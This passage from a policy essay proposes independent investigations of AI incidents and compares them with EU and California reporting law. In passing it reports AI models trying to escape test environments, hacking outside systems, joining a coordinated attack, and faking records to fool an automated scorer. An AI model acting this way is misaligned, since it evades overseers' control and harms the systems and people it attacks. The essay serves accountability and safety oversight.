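| Preservation | One day after a trigger | Duty manager | Secure copies of logs, model version, instructions, policies and staff messages |
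| Rapid review | Three weeks | Trained employee with no part in the events | First chronology, urgent fixes and a list of what is still unknown |
| Full investigation | Six months | Outside chair and panel | Combined chronology, reruns, comparison cases and findings |
| Action plan | With the published report | A named executive for each action | A deadline, and a test that the old system would have failed |
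| Follow-up | After six and 18 months, and with each major model | Outside body | Published test results |

The triggers for an investigation should depend on the harm and the company's connection to it, so that nobody has to prove first that the AI system was to blame. A death or serious injury would qualify if the company's filters or staff had flagged the account, or if a family, coroner or police force credibly reported that a chatbot was involved. A case would also qualify if a model entered an outside system without permission or tried to hide its actions from staff. The company should publish its list of triggers and count the cases that meet them each year, including any it decided not to investigate.

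The rapid review is meant to stop further harm. Anthropic announced several changes on 31 August 2026, before it had finished analysing its incidents. One, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, was an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic did not need to know why Claude had behaved as it did to see that such a check would help.

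A rapid review should label its explanations as provisional. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR had begun investigating, staff were gathering a complete set of transcripts for it when they realised that the search had missed some. They found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

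For the full investigation, the company would write an IMR like the one proposed for death reviews, and every affected organisation would be invited to write its own. If another company was attacked, it should have a seat on the panel. If a user was harmed, a relative or an advocate could put questions through the chair, as Dawn's sister did. If the harm affected many users, as with GPT-4o, the chair could ask for volunteers and interview a sample, including people who had liked the model.

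Near misses deserve some of the same effort because they are far more common than disasters, and people can usually discuss them more freely when there is no bereaved family and perhaps no lawsuit. Each quarter, the company could rerun a random sample of cases in which a safeguard or chance prevented harm. The research model that stopped its own attack would look like a success until the reruns showed that it usually continued the attack. A near miss that becomes a serious harm in most reruns should go to a full investigation.

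Developers could also study comparison cases, so that they don't draw lessons only from disasters. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% quickly joined in. Of the few that didn't, one identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, as shown in a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Investigators could rerun that agent and its neighbours to see whether it refused because of something in its instructions, an earlier message it had read, or chance.

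### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. For the most capable general-purpose models, developers have had to document serious incidents since August 2025 and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report:

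- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm, for example to someone's health.

Under the code, a developer should also analyse the root cause, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. Providers have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. They must investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. In 2026 EU legislators moved to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. A general-purpose chatbot would often not be classed as high-risk.

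A death counts as a "serious incident" if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" helps, but a company still has to decide whether its product probably contributed before it has to report anything, whereas a DHR panel can start work without deciding this first.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers certain thefts of a model and losses of control that cause death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A shooting like Tumbler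 Ridge would probably not qualify.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify under SB 53, and a lawyer could argue either way. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. The agents faked records, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not people.

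Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Neither California nor the EU requires an independent chair, a hearing for those harmed, or published recommendations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses the METR investigation alongside another California bill, SB 813, in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. That bill concerns independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety and might one day be able to supply chairs for reviews.

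### Who chooses the reviewers

One LessWrong reader argued that no other industry would call the Hugging Face investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and might not invite back investigators who displeased it. The reader praised the investigators' work but objected to OpenAI's terms. Another reader, answering a separate complaint that the investigation was too small and narrow, pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. The report contains findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, and the investigators disclose their restrictions, but they depended on the company's goodwill throughout.

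The critic's preferred model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. Aircraft makers give it technical help but do not control the investigation or the report. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it publicly tracks the responses. Federal law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI developer might need similar limited protection before it would write a frank IMR.

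DHRs are less independent than the NTSB, because the partnership that appoints the chair includes agencies whose conduct the chair will examine. But an AI company could accept an outside chair without waiting for a new law. An outside body could keep a list of qualified chairs and assign one to each case, and the chair could choose the dates and questions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR over its hacking incidents is better than OpenAI's in some of these respects. METR gets eight weeks, can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary. It would be better for the agreement to give METR a fixed right to extend than to rely on that intention.

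### Secrecy, speed and repetition

Companies can legitimately withhold some details from a public report. Explaining exactly how agents had broken into a system would help the next attacker, and a description of how a model was trained may be valuable to competitors. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but an investigator would need that context to look for the origin of the behaviour. A government body such as AISI could receive the full report and state publicly whether the redactions changed any important conclusion.

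AI systems change quickly, which is a stronger objection to copying DHRs closely. The faulty version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so a three-year review of it would have made no sense. But many findings stay relevant after a model is replaced. A company that overrides its testers' doubts can do so again with the next release, and Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of the replica runs. The six-month limit should be long enough for a proper investigation and short enough that the people who made the decisions still remember them.

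Repeated recommendations are already a problem for AI companies. Biased reasoning and recklessness were behind Anthropic's hacking incidents, and the company had described milder forms of both faults in documents published with earlier models. Its checks before release still gave no warning of anything so severe. Documenting the faults did not fix them, just as some GPs did not ask about abuse even though their health boards had a policy of asking.

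A developer has a better way than a homicide review team to find out whether a remedy has worked, because it can run the same test on every new model before release. But it could train the model to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault. An outside body should therefore write some versions of the test and keep them from the company until the model is finished. Milwaukee's agencies acted on recommendations mostly where a committee was checking, and a developer with a product to launch may behave the same way.
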